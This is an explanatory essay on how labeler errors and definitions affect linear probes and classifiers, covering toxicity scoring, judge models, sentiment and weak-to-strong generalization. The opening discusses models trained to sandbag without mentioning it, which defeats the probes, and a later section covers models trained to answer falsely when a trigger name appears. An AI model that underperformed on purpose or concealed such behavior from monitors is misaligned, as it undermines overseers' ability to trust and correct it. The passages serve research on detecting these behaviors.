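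Another way to test a probe is to remove the text that gives the label away. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* tests probes for sycophancy, bias and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) this way. Filtering out telltale text, such as the system prompt or the model's written reasoning, lowered the probes' AUC by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting.

They also trained models to show a behavior without mentioning it. On these models, the probes' AUC fell from 0.74 in the unfiltered tests to 0.58 for bias, and from 0.89 to 0.51 for sandbagging. The sandbagging probe did little better than chance when the text didn't mention sandbagging.

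This is strong evidence that the unfiltered scores overstated what the probes could detect, but weaker evidence that the models have no internal trace of the behavior. The telltale tokens may be where a model computes what to do, so filtering them out could remove real signals too. The special training may also have changed how the models represent the behavior.

*The Illusion of Intent* reports an even larger drop for probes that detect malicious requests. When the researchers removed the most predictive words, the AUC fell from 1.0 to below 0.10. The probe was ranking nearly all pairs of harmful and harmless requests in the wrong order, so reversing its output would give an AUC above 0.90. If the information had disappeared, the AUC would have been about 0.5. The result shows that the probe depended on those words and that the edited requests still differed systematically from the harmless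 ones.

Removing a cue that gives away the label can also remove the label itself. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) probed a model for three types of reasoning in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, taking the questions for each type from a different dataset. The probes were 100% accurate, but accuracy fell to chance after the researchers subtracted everything predictable from the source dataset, the number of answer options and the response length.

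Each reasoning type came from its own dataset, so the source determined the label, and a linear probe had to fall to chance whatever the model represents. The experiment therefore can't show that the model lacks distinct types of reasoning, only that the original 100% accuracy was no evidence for them. To separate reasoning type from source, a researcher would need examples of all three types in the same format.

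### Classifiers trained on model-made labels

Text classification offers more direct evidence of how a labeler's mistakes spread, because researchers often train a small language model on a larger one's labels and then test it on independent labels. This training changes the small model's weights, while training a probe leaves the language model being probed unchanged, so the small model may copy mistakes more easily than a linear probe would.

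In *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk*, Lu and Smith (2025) trained the same classifier on each dataset's original labels and on labels from two small Qwen2.5 models (3 and 7 billion parameters). The table gives the classifier's accuracy in percent.

| Task | Original labels | Labels from the 3B model | Labels from the 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 93.8 | 93.3 | 93.0 |
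| Product categories | 96.3 | 66.1 | 92.7 |
| Political stance in manifestos | 83.6 | 66.0 | 71.5 |
| Hateful and offensive tweets | 91.1 | 86.9 | 83.9 |

Training on model-made labels barely lowered the classifier's score for film reviews. For product categories, it lowered the score by 30 points with the smaller labeler and by less than 4 with the larger one. On the tweets, however, the larger labeler's labels produced the worse classifier. Both the labelers and the classifiers did worst on rare classes, so their mistakes were not spread evenly.

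With model-made labels, accuracy also stopped improving earlier as the training set grew. Lu and Smith explain this by splitting the classifier's expected error into two parts. The first is the distance between the true label probabilities and the labeler's. The second is the distance between the labeler's probabilities and those the classifier learns, and it is the only part that more data reduces.

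The toxicity example shows how much error remains. Suppose the labeler now flags nine in ten of the harmless texts that mention a group. The usual measure of distance is the logarithm of the ratio of the true label's probability to the probability the labeler gives it, which for these texts is ln(1/0.1), or 2.3. They make up a tenth of all texts, so the average error settles at 0.23, no matter how many texts the labeler processes.

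Other studies find smaller losses. *LLM-Based Weak Annotation for Cybersecurity Tweet Classification* (2026) compared four classifiers trained on 1,497 human labels with the same classifiers trained on equally many model-made ones. The human labels gave F1 scores (which reflect both missed cases and false alarms) 2.9 to 3.3 points higher. With 11,451 model-made labels, the gap shrank to between 1.1 and 2.3 points. Producing those labels and choosing the labeler cost less than 70 cents, so model-made labels may be a good choice when a point or two of F1 doesn't matter. *Knowledge Distillation in Automated Annotation* (2024) likewise found that, over 14 tasks, classifiers trained on model-made labels did only slightly worse than those trained on human labels.

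A small overall loss doesn't show which mistakes remain. *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels* (2026) examined where a classifier trained to find names in text went wrong. The labeler had also made an error on 78.9% of the names the classifier missed, 81.1% of those it marked only in part, and 55.1% of those it gave the wrong type. Some overlap is expected because some names are difficult for any system, but the differences suggest that the classifier inherited some kinds of error from the labeler much more than others.

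Classifiers can also have the same ratio of false alarms to missed cases while their errors differ in other ways. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) compared hate-speech classifiers trained on human labels with ones trained on labels from a GPT model. Both made about 2.1 false alarms for every missed case. But the classifiers trained on GPT's labels were more confident in their mistakes, with confidence above 90% in 11% to 30% of their errors, compared with 2% to 14% for those trained on human labels.

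Patterned labeling errors would make a classifier confidently wrong. In the original toxicity example, the labeler marks every text that mentions a group as "toxic", so a classifier that learned the labels perfectly would be certain that the harmless texts mentioning a group were toxic. If the labeler had made its 100 mistakes at random, the same classifier would give every harmless text a 20% chance of being toxic and flag none of them. Moderation services often send only low-confidence cases to human reviewers, so the reviewers would seldom see the harmless texts that the classifier was certain were toxic.

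## What does a toxicity or sentiment probe measure when one classifier defines the concept?

People disagree about which real comments are toxic, unlike in the invented example of a labeler that flagged every group mention, where everyone knew which texts were toxic. A classifier's labels for real comments contain mistakes and also reflect one meaning of "toxic", and a probe trained on those labels learns both.

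### A wrong label or a different definition

Suppose that of 1,000 comments, 100 attack people for their religion or race, 200 insult someone for other reasons, and 700 do neither. If one labeler flags only the 100 attacks, as hate speech, and another flags all 300 rude comments, both are correct by their own definitions.

When a detector outputs only yes or no, its AUC is the average of the share of positives it flags and the share of negatives it doesn't flag. A perfect hate speech detector graded against the broad labels flags a third of the positives and none of the negatives, so its AUC is (0.33 + 1)/2, or 0.67. A perfect rudeness detector graded against the narrow labels flags all the positives but also 200 of the 900 negatives, so its AUC is 0.89.

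Human raters don't all apply the same definition of toxicity either, even to the same comment. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022) compares a control pool of raters with a pool of LGBTQ raters. In the control pool, 80% rated "I feel the same fear for the gay members of my family" as toxic, but none of the LGBTQ raters did. All of the LGBTQ raters and none of the control raters found a comment toxic when it hoped that a parasite would drive certain women to suicide. These examples don't show how often the groups disagree, but neither pool's ratings can be treated as the correct labels for the other.

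Some labels are wrong under any definition. Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, scores comments for toxicity from 0 to 1. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) reports that in scores published in 2020, the API gave 0.87 to "Semen Padang Football Club is an Indonesian professional football club". By February 2023 the score was 0.01, which is clearly a correction. Over the same period, the score for "They have made assloads of animated shorts" rose from 0.14 to 0.60, which is a correction only if swearing is toxic even when it isn't aimed at anyone.

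### How Perspective defines toxicity

In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) surveyed 241 papers that use or study the service. Of these, 18 were critiques, 83 tested Perspective as a classifier, and 140 used it as a measuring tool: 61 to evaluate language models, 50 to study online discussion and 29 to filter training data. Those 140 papers in effect defined "toxic" as whatever Perspective flagged.

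Jigsaw publicly defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the instructions to the raters who labeled the training data required only one of these conditions. Raters could therefore label a rude joke toxic even if it wouldn't make anyone leave, or a polite message that drives people away because someone keeps posting it, though neither meets the public definition. The link between the two conditions is also doubtful, since Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing toxic content from people's feeds made them spend less time on social media.

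The score is easy to misread. Hartmann and colleagues report that Jigsaw normalizes it on a dataset that is half toxic, while real collections contain far fewer toxic comments. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) reports that raters found 8% of its 1.8 million comments toxic.

If the score were perfectly calibrated on the half-toxic dataset, 70% of the comments scoring 0.7 there would be toxic, which is odds of 7 to 3. In a collection where 8% of comments are toxic, multiplying those odds by 8/92 gives about 0.20, or a 17% chance that a comment scoring 0.7 is toxic. A comment scoring 0.5 would have an 8% chance of being toxic, and a comment would need to score 0.92 to have an even chance.

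Researchers nevertheless turn the score into a yes-or-no label, often at 0.5. RealToxicityPrompts, a set of about 100,000 sentence beginnings for testing whether language models continue them with toxic text, uses that threshold. Pozzobon and colleagues noticed that a score of exactly 0.5 counts as toxic in its paper but not in its code. The comment about fear for gay relatives scored 0.5, so its label could depend on whether a researcher followed the paper or the code. Jigsaw recommends a threshold of 0.7, according to *Toxic Bias* (Nogara, Pierri and colleagues, 2024).

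### Identity terms, dialect and German

The best-known flaw in toxicity classifiers is that they can score harmless sentences as toxic because they contain words for certain groups of people. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, studied models that Jigsaw trained on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Early versions gave high toxicity scores to sentences like "I am a gay man". The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of comments overall. About 9.6% of the test comments were toxic. If the share was similar in the training data, roughly 58% of the comments containing "gay" were toxic (0.03 × 0.096/0.005).

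All of those human labels could have been right. The classifier went wrong because the sample contained so few harmless uses of the word "gay". Jigsaw itself says that "I am a gay man" isn't toxic, so the classifier made an error rather than applying a different definition of toxicity.

Dixon and colleagues added 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles that contained the affected terms. On a test set of simple sentences, such as "I hate all" followed by a group's name, the average AUC rose from 0.952 to 0.960. It fell to 0.946 when they added the same number of random passages instead.

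Borkan and colleagues then compared the first version of Perspective's toxicity model with the sixth, which Jigsaw had trained with this remedy. They measured how often a toxic sentence without a given term scored above a harmless sentence with it. The rate rose from 43% in the first version to 91% in the sixth for "homosexual", and from 57% to 84% for "gay".

When both sentences contained the term, even the first version ranked them correctly 98% of the time. It could tell abuse from harmless talk about gay people, but it scored both too high. A researcher can also check a probe by pairing toxic texts that don't mention a group with harmless texts that do. In the invented example, the faulty labels did the most damage in this comparison.

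The remedy helped less on real comments than on these simple sentences. Results on short comments improved for most groups, but not for "black" and "asian", which had received no extra training passages. Results across comments of all lengths changed little.

Human toxicity labels can also be biased against a dialect. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, found that annotators of several widely used datasets tended to rate text with features of African American English as more toxic. They also found that models trained on those datasets labeled tweets in that dialect, and tweets by people who identified as African American, as offensive up to twice as often as others. They attribute the problem to annotators' insensitivity to dialect differences. Similar annotators auditing the classifier would therefore have marked its mistakes as correct.

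German text also scores too high. Nogara and colleagues scored about 2.7 million tweets from 11 European countries in September 2022. The median score was 0.075 in the German-speaking countries and 0.023 elsewhere. To test whether German speakers simply write ruder tweets, the researchers machine-translated a random sample of 10,000 German tweets about vaccines into English. The German versions scored higher than the English ones, by a median of 0.085. For Italian tweets translated into English, the difference was close to zero. Italian tweets also scored higher when translated into German, so it is unlikely that translation had merely softened the German tweets.

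The medians were far below any usual threshold, but the difference was largest among high-scoring tweets. At a threshold of 0.7, Perspective would remove about ten times as many tweets in German as in English translation. More than 10% of the German results had one of a few exact scores, which looks like a technical fault.

A multilingual toxicity probe can score above chance by detecting only the language if the labeler flags one language more often than another. Suppose the labeler flags 2% of 10,000 English comments and 20% of their German translations. German then makes up 91% of the comments labeled "toxic" and 45% of the rest, so a probe that detects only the language would have an AUC of 0.5 + (0.91 − 0.45)/2, or 0.73.

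Some of these findings are old. Borkan and colleagues published theirs in 2019, and Jigsaw's team described a new generation of multilingual models in 2022. Pozzobon and colleagues found that many prompts containing "black" or "white" dropped below the toxicity threshold between 2020 and 2023, so later versions probably reduced the problem with identity terms further. Hartmann and colleagues still list African American English among the content that Perspective flags too often, but the studies they cite for this date from 2019 and 2021. The German scores come from 2022 and 2023, and Jigsaw may have changed them since without announcing it.

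### Silent updates and the closure

Jigsaw announces changes to Perspective on a mailing list, but warns that it can't announce every model update. Users can't keep using an older version. Pozzobon and colleagues measured the effects of these updates by rescoring texts that other researchers had scored earlier.

The number of toxic prompts in RealToxicityPrompts fell from 21,744 to 11,676 by February 2023, a 46% drop, though the paper gives 49%. About 10,000 prompts had changed from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 had changed the other way.

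If a probe reproduced the 2020 labels perfectly, nearly half of the prompts it flagged would be false alarms under the 2023 labels. Its AUC would still be about 0.93, because 10,000 false alarms are a small share of more than 87,000 non-toxic prompts. Someone who looked only at the AUC would probably not notice that the labeler now marks about half as many prompts as toxic.

The updates also affected comparisons between models. HELM, a public benchmark, had scored the output of 37 language models as each one was added. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same output in April 2023, when the benchmark was about six months old. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th place to 23rd in the ranking by share of output classified as toxic. The scores of 13 models changed, which changed the ranks of 24.

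Papers that copy older results have the same problem. UDDIA, a method for making a model's output less toxic, had been compared with results copied from an earlier paper. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored everything together, one toxicity measure for UDDIA fell from 33.2% to 23.6%, but UDDIA did worse relative to the other methods than in the published comparison. Many of the updates to Perspective were probably improvements, but they still made it unsafe to train a probe on scores that came with a dataset and test it on text that Perspective scored later.

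Jigsaw will close the service on December 31, 2026, and won't help users move to another tool, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Researchers will still be able to train probes on the scores that Hartmann and colleagues have released for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. But they won't be able to score new texts, so they couldn't check, for example, whether replacing "gay" with "tall" in a flagged comment changes its score. Stockfish 8 no longer changes either, but anyone can still run it on a new position.

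Detoxify, the most widely used open replacement, also reflects Jigsaw's concept of toxicity because its developers trained it on data from Jigsaw's public competitions. They warn that it scores profanity as toxic regardless of the author's tone or intent.

### Do judge models follow the definition they receive?

A researcher using a judge model can write the definition into the prompt, which seems to avoid relying on a classifier's built-in definition. Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026) tested how far judges follow the prompt's definition in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*. Their summary of the work, *The Hidden Assumptions Behind AI Labels*, gives the example of "you are awful at this", which might count as toxic in an online game, where the rules cover disruptive behavior, but isn't hate speech, because it targets no protected group.

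Nine models labeled 1,000 texts from each of five datasets, and each dataset had its own definition of "toxic", "hateful" or "offensive". On average, the models matched the datasets' labels 80.3% of the time when the prompt gave only the concept's name, and 82.0% when it included the dataset's definition.

The definition changed 11.3% of the labels, so it had more effect than the net gain of 1.7 points suggests. With only two classes, every change either corrects a mistake or introduces one, so about 6.5% of all labels must have changed from wrong to right and 4.8% from right to wrong.

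Across the different prompts, extra instructions or examples corrected 34.8% of the judge's original mistakes, but only 20.8% of those where it had reported more than 90% confidence. Some of these apparent mistakes may be labeling errors in the datasets, whose annotators didn't necessarily follow the written definition either.

Casanova and colleagues also gave the judges definitions from other datasets. A narrow definition of hate speech made them flag too few texts, by 12 percentage points (78.5% accuracy), and a broad definition of toxicity in games made them flag too many, by 13 points (76.4% accuracy). One borrowed definition worked slightly better than the correct ones, at 82.6%. The judges' average confidence stayed between 85% and 91% across all the definitions, so it did not indicate when a definition was wrong for the task.

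Casanova and colleagues describe the judges as adjusting their decision threshold to fit the definition. If the judges mostly do this, changing the definition may hardly change a probe's direction. A researcher who asks for hate speech labels could get labels for general offensiveness with a stricter cut-off. Testing this requires comments that should get different labels under the two definitions, like the 200 ordinary insults in the example at the start of this section. A judge that applies the hate speech definition should label even the harshest of them as not hate speech.

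It helps to choose a judge model that already describes the concept much as the dataset defines it. Casanova and colleagues asked nine models to explain what makes content toxic, and measured how similar each answer was to each dataset's definition. After they removed the differences between datasets, similarity had a correlation of 0.41 with accuracy. Similarity therefore accounts for about 17% of the remaining variation in accuracy, so the check can help a researcher shortlist judges but can't replace human labels. The models date from 2023 to 2025, and newer ones may follow definitions more closely.

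Judge models therefore solve part of the problem. Researchers can write the definition themselves, which they can't do with Perspective, and with downloadable models they can also control the version. They still have to test whether the labels match the definition for each judge and each concept.

### Stars, word lists and sentiment classifiers

The usual sentiment labelers define sentiment in different ways, even though nearly everyone would call "a wonderful film" positive. A star rating records the reviewer's verdict on the product. A word-list program adds up values for the words on its list, much as a handcrafted chess evaluation adds up its terms. A fine-tuned classifier's definition comes from the people or programs that labeled its training texts.

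The table shows three invented reviews, with a word list that gives "great" and "superb" +1 and "bad" and "dull" −1.

| Review | Reviewer's stars | Word-list score |
|---|---|---|
| Not a bad film at all. | 4 | −1 |
| Great, another two-hour car chase. | 1 | +1 |
| Superb acting, but a dull plot and a bad ending. | 3 | −1 |

The program gets the first review wrong because it ignores "not". A rule that reverses the next listed word would fix this, but it would also turn "not only bad but dull" into a neutral review. A fine-tuned classifier can learn to classify both phrases correctly if its training data contain enough similar examples.

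Sarcasm is harder to label from the text alone. The star rating is correct for the second review because the reviewer was sarcastic only in the text. A classifier trained on star-labeled reviews may learn that "Great, another" often introduces a complaint, but a fan of car chases could write the same sentence sincerely, and a labeler that uses only the text can't label both reviews correctly.

The mixed review may have no right label. Researchers who want yes-or-no labels can drop three-star reviews, but then the probe's score doesn't cover mixed opinions. The word list labels the review negative only because it mentions two faults and one strength. A two-class classifier must label it positive or negative, and confidence near 50% could mean either that the review is mixed or that the classifier is uncertain.

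Star ratings also depend on things that have little to do with the tone of the text. Someone may praise a novel for three paragraphs and give it one star because the courier delivered it damaged. A probe that classifies this review as positive is wrong according to the star rating, though most readers would also call the review positive.

High overall accuracy can hide these problems. If 2% of reviews are sarcastic, a labeler that gets every one of them wrong can still be 98% accurate, so the good average accuracy of Lu and Smith's film-review classifier doesn't show how well it handled sarcasm. The toxicity study offers some indirect evidence about judges. Casanova and colleagues found that adding examples to the prompt corrected 45.0% of 3,052 mistakes on two additional datasets, one for irony and one for subjective language. Detecting irony isn't the same as judging sentiment, but a judge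 that misses the irony in the car-chase review will probably call it positive.

The choice of labeler also affects what we can conclude from a high probe score. Word-list labels depend only on which words appear, and a language model's activations carry plenty of information about that, so a probe can do well on them even if the model doesn't represent the reviewer's opinion. Matching the star ratings of sarcastic reviews would be much better evidence that the model represents that opinion.

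### Naming the classifier as the target

A researcher can avoid many of these difficulties by making a narrower claim. "Comments that Perspective scored above 0.5 in February 2023" is a precise concept, and Perspective's labels for it are correct by definition. The same is true of Stockfish 8's terms when a study treats them only as functions of a position.

Such a probe can be useful to a company that screens its chatbot's replies with the same classifier. The company might want to use the activations for early warning that the next reply will fail the screen. For that purpose, the probe needs to predict the classifier's decisions, including the wrong ones.

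Some research questions are about the classifier itself. Hartmann and colleagues report that Google and DeepMind have used Perspective to remove text from training data. A researcher who wants to know whether this filtering affected the resulting model should label texts with Perspective's scores from that time. Human corrections would make those labels less suitable, because the filter removed what Perspective flagged, whether or not people would have found it toxic.

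The defense fails when a paper's conclusion names a different concept from the one in its method. Hartmann and colleagues describe papers that study hate speech, political incivility or the safety of language models but measure Perspective's toxicity score, without mentioning the difference. The difference can be large. They cite a study by Gervais and colleagues of tweets by members of the US Congress, in which Perspective's F1 score against human labels for incivility did not exceed 0.33 at any threshold.

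Even if a probe's name is accurate, the model may not have a matching concept. A linear probe can combine separate information about insults, swearing and group names, as it could combine the parts of Stockfish's threats term. A researcher who calls a probe a toxicity probe should at least report its scores for sentences like "I am a gay man".

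## Can the probed model be right where its labeler is wrong?

Sometimes it can. The probe for AlphaZero described the queen-capture outliers better than Stockfish's formula did, and experiments with language models have found similar cases. But a probe that disagrees with its labeler may itself be wrong.

Suppose a labeler gets 5% of statements wrong, a probe gets 15% wrong, and their mistakes are independent. The labeler alone is wrong on 0.05 × 0.85, or 4.3%, of the statements, and the probe alone on 0.15 × 0.95, or 14.3%. The labeler is wrong in only 23% of their disagreements. Among statements where the probe is very confident, if the probe gets only 2% wrong, the labeler's share rises to 72%. Statements where the probe confidently disagrees with the label are a good place to look for labeling errors, provided that the probe's confidence is a reliable guide to its accuracy.

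### Three causes of a disagreement

Suppose a judge model labels "Amsterdam is the capital of the Netherlands" as false because the Dutch government sits in The Hague, but a probe gives the sentence a very high truth score.

The first possible cause is a labeling error. Amsterdam is the capital under the Dutch constitution, so the label is wrong, and the researcher can confirm this without examining the model.

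That doesn't show that the model represents the fact, because the probe could be right by luck. It may be a weak probe that has learned to react to the word "Amsterdam", perhaps because most of the training sentences with that word were true. Or it may have found a different concept in the model, such as whether a city is the largest in its country, which is also true of Amsterdam. Testing the probe on a few more sentences can help separate these explanations.

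| Sentence | If the probe reads truth | If it reacts to "Amsterdam" | If it detects largest cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam is the capital of the Netherlands. | high | high | high |
| Amsterdam is the capital of Belgium. | low | high | low |
| Istanbul is the capital of Turkey. | low | no prediction | high |
| Ankara is the capital of Turkey. | high | no prediction | low |

A real test would need dozens of countries. Retraining the probe on different sentences would also help, since an accidental association with one word should disappear. If the probe detects largest cities, the researcher should ask the model for the capital of Turkey. If the model reliably answers "Ankara", it has the information and the probe has found the wrong direction.

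The judge might also have used "capital" to mean the seat of government. Its label would then be correct by that definition, and checking an atlas could not settle the disagreement. The researcher would have to decide which definition the study needs.

A deeper search can often settle whether a chess position is winning, and a good source can do the same for a factual claim. There may be no comparable way to settle whether a text is toxic, because groups of raters can disagree.

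A probe's confidence can't settle whether it is right where its labeler is wrong. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested methods for finding truth without any labels, or with labels only for an easier task. They used a mix of solutions to math problems and political opinions that a liberal or a conservative might hold. A good method would give the opinions middling scores, because they are neither true nor false. But for every one of these methods, the opinions accounted for more than 40% of the variation in scores, so the scores were almost as confident for the opinions as for the math.

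### Students that beat their labelers

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues give the best-known evidence that a model can be more accurate than its labeler. They fine-tuned a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a larger model on those labels. They then compared the larger model with a copy of it trained on correct labels.

The measure is the share of the performance gap that the student closes. If the labeler is 60% accurate, the student 70%, and a copy of the student trained on correct labels 80%, the student has recovered half of the gap. On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model. On chess puzzles, the recovered share was close to zero with the smallest labelers but could exceed 40% when labeler and student were closer in size. In predicting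 which chatbot answer people preferred, students usually recovered only about 10%.

The students did better than their labelers but still copied some of the labelers' mistakes. Burns and colleagues found that, in many cases, students agreed with the labeler noticeably more often than the labeler was right. Suppose the labeler is right on 70 of 100 yes-or-no questions, the student is right on 80, and they agree on 80. They must both be right on 65 and both wrong on 15, so the student has corrected half of the labeler's 30 mistakes and copied the other half. If their mistakes were independent, they would share only 6.

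Larger students copied fewer of the labeler's mistakes, although they had more capacity to learn them. Longer training could increase the copying. When the student was much larger than the labeler, its accuracy against the correct labels often rose and then fell during the first pass through the training data. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap, but finding that moment requires correct labels.

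Burns and colleagues got a larger gain by adding a term to the training objective that rewards the student for being confident in its own predictions, even when they contradict the labels. For the largest student and the smallest labeler, this raised the median share recovered on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%, but it made smaller students perform slightly worse.

These results don't carry over directly to probing. Burns and colleagues warn that their student models had already trained on much correct human-written text, which may have made the right answers unusually easy to bring out. Current probe studies also often reverse the roles, with a newer commercial model labeling the answers of a smaller open one. A probe on Llama-3.1-8B has fewer chances to correct GPT-5 mini than GPT-4 had to correct a model at the level of GPT-2.

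#### When disagreement means improvement

*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) analyzes this effect mathematically. For classification, it finds that the limits come mainly from the labeler's quality and the training objective, and it warns against training too long on the labeler's output. For regression, it proves that under certain assumptions the student outperforms the labeler by at least the amount they disagree.

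The simplest version of the regression result applies to linear probes. Suppose one activation is 1, 1, −1 and −1 on four texts, and the true scores are ten times the activation, or 10, 10, −10 and −10. A labeler gives the first text 16 instead of 10 and gets the others right. The probe that best fits these labels multiplies the activation by 11.5, so it is off by 1.5 on every text.

The labeler's squared error is 6², or 36, and the probe's squared errors add up to 9, an improvement of 27. The squared differences between the probe and the labels also add up to 27. For a least-squares probe on its training data, the improvement always equals this sum if the true score is a weighted sum of the activations.

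Now suppose the labeler exaggerates every score by half and gives 15, 15, −15 and −15. The probe fits these labels perfectly, so its scores are the same as the labeler's and no more accurate. A probe can correct the part of the labeler's error that it can't predict from the activations, but it learns the rest.

The argument requires the true score to be a weighted sum of the activations. If it isn't, some of the disagreement between the probe and the labeler comes from the probe's failure to represent the true score. A large residual could then mean that the probe is worse than the labeler.

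### Models trained to give wrong answers

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) tested whether activations can contain the right answer when the output is wrong. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, they trained models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to follow a false rule when it contained "Bob". They made 96 such models from eight base models and 12 datasets. For addition, the false rule accepted sums whose first digit was one too high. For review sentiment, the rule counted any review containing one of 2,000 positive words as positive.

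Linear probes were trained on correct labels in the Alice prompts and tested on the Bob prompts. During training, the right answer was also the answer the model was about to give, so a probe could have learned to predict either one. The Bob prompts separate the two because the model can give a wrong answer there. Probes in the middle layers usually still gave the right answer, while those in the later layers sometimes followed the model's wrong output.

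A researcher who probes only the last layer could therefore mistake what the model outputs for the best information it has. Mallen and colleagues suggest choosing the earliest layer that reaches 95% of the best above-chance score on the training task. If the best AUC is 0.90, which is 0.40 above chance, they would choose the first layer to reach 0.88.

The best probes recovered 89% of the difference between the false and the correct contexts. In a harder test, the researchers trained the probes only on Alice's easy questions and tested them on Bob's hard ones, and the best method had an AUC of 0.79. Probes trained on Bob's false labels scored 0.53 on the same questions, and probes trained and tested with correct labels in Alice's prompts scored 0.87.

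In the sentiment task, probes trained on the word-list rule in Bob's prompts predicted the true sentiment of the hard reviews with an AUC of 0.69. The best probes trained on Alice's easy reviews reached about 0.97 on the same hard reviews. Bob's activations contained the right answer, but the probes trained on the false labels mostly missed it.

This comparison probably exaggerates the danger of bad labels, because the models had been trained to compute the false rule in Bob's prompts. An ordinary model might not compute such a rule, so a probe might not find it. The task about regional capitals gives some support for this. Its false rule called a city the capital if it was the most populous in its region, yet probes trained on that rule still reached 0.89 against the truth, compared with 0.93 for probes trained on correct labels. Mallen and colleagues say the models had difficulty learning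 this rule. The largest city is also often the capital, so many of the false labels would have been correct anyway.

The main result is good evidence that a model can represent a right answer that it doesn't give. It is weaker evidence that a probe can overcome a bad labeler, because the successful probes learned from correct labels. One remedy the approach suggests is to train the probe on cases where the labels are easy to verify, then use it where they aren't.

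### Probes that beat a judge's own verdict

A judge model is a language model, so researchers can probe it too. In *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes*, Maiya, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave judges two texts to compare, added each possible verdict to the prompt in turn, and probed the difference between the two resulting sets of activations. Probes trained on human labels agreed with people more often than the judges' prompted answers did. Probes trained without labels also beat the prompted answers for every model except the smallest, which had 0.5 billion parameters.

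Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, tested 50 judges on a set of answer pairs from LLMBar built so that the better-looking answer is the worse one. The judges' verdicts agreed with the human labels 45.6% of the time, after averaging over both orders of the answers. Probes trained on human labels for the same set reached 84.6%, with no change to the judges' weights.

Much of this gain came from answer length. Always choosing the shorter answer is right 79.9% of the time on this set, and a probe could easily learn to do that. After Mukherjee and Sitaram removed the influence of length and eight other surface features, the probes still reached 68.6%, compared with 50.7% with shuffled labels. The judges' activations therefore contained some information about quality that their verdicts didn't reflect, but less than the headline figure suggests.

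The gain depended heavily on the benchmark. On RewardBench 2, the probes reached 90.7% and the order-averaged verdicts 68.4%, but a classifier that used only answer length reached 96%. On JudgeBench, where length was almost useless for picking the better answer, the probes and the verdicts were within half a percentage point of each other. On hh-rlhf, a set of chatbot conversations, the probes scored slightly lower than the verdicts. Probes also gave no advantage on two tasks where the judge graded one answer at a time.

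This suggests a way to improve machine-made labels. A researcher can use some human labels to train a probe on the judge, rather than only to check the judge, and let the probe assign the labels. Mukherjee and Sitaram tried this on LLMBar by training a small model on preferences labeled in three ways. On 80 test items, the model was right 46.3% of the time after training on the judge's verdicts, 78.7% after training on the probe's labels and 82.5% after training on human labels. The small model may also have learned the probe's bias toward short answers, which would help on this benchmark and could hurt elsewhere.

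### Shared mistakes

When the model and the labeler have learned from the same text, they may make the same mistakes, just as several websites copied the wrong museum date from a guidebook. These shared mistakes don't produce large residuals.

In the first example of this section, the labeler was wrong on 5% of statements and the probe on 15%. Suppose the probe now shares four fifths of the labeler's mistakes. It is then right where the labeler is wrong on only 1% of statements, compared with 4.3% before. The probe alone is wrong on another 11%, so the labeler is wrong in only one of every 12 disagreements. A researcher who checked every disagreement would still miss four fifths of the labeling errors.

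Judges seem to share some biases. Mukherjee and Sitaram found a direction in each judge's activations that corresponded to its bias about length, and directions from one judge shifted the scores of another. They didn't measure how many mistakes the judges had in common or whether shared training text was the cause. Still, switching to a second judge is a poor substitute for checking a sample against primary sources or careful human labels.

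### Probes that follow something other than truth

Unusual wording can also make a truth probe fail. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, added typos to true and false statements, changed their word order, negated them and translated them into French and Spanish. They used the probability a model assigned to each text to estimate how similar the text was to the model's training data. Across ten models, true and false statements became harder to separate as this estimated similarity fell.

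Haller and colleagues trained new probes on the altered statements, so the failure of old probes on new wording can't fully explain the drop. The drop also appeared on exam questions that the model had answered correctly in their original form. The researchers conclude that the models' representations of truth depend on superficial resemblance to the training data.

Part of the drop could instead come from flaws in the altered statements. Programs made the changes, and a bad translation or faulty negation can alter whether a statement is true while its label stays the same. Heavy typos can also make a statement unreadable. The results still support checking large residuals by rewriting each statement in plain, common wording and seeing whether the disagreement remains.

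Removing the labeler doesn't solve the problem, because a label-free method may find a property more prominent in the activations than truth. One such method looks for a direction that gives opposite scores to a statement marked true and the same statement marked false, but many properties besides truth can satisfy that condition.

Canavan and colleagues tested this with statements from a fact-checking website, each labeled for both accuracy and political leaning. The two labels were uncorrelated. Even when the prompt asked whether a statement was factually correct, nearly all the methods gave answers that matched political leaning better than accuracy. The exception combined many label-free probes into one.

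They also added to math problems a character who agreed with one of two solutions at random. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2.

Easier training data gave no reliable protection either. A probe trained only on correctly labeled number comparisons was among the methods that followed political leaning. This limits the remedy suggested by the Alice and Bob experiments, where the easy and hard questions at least came from the same task.

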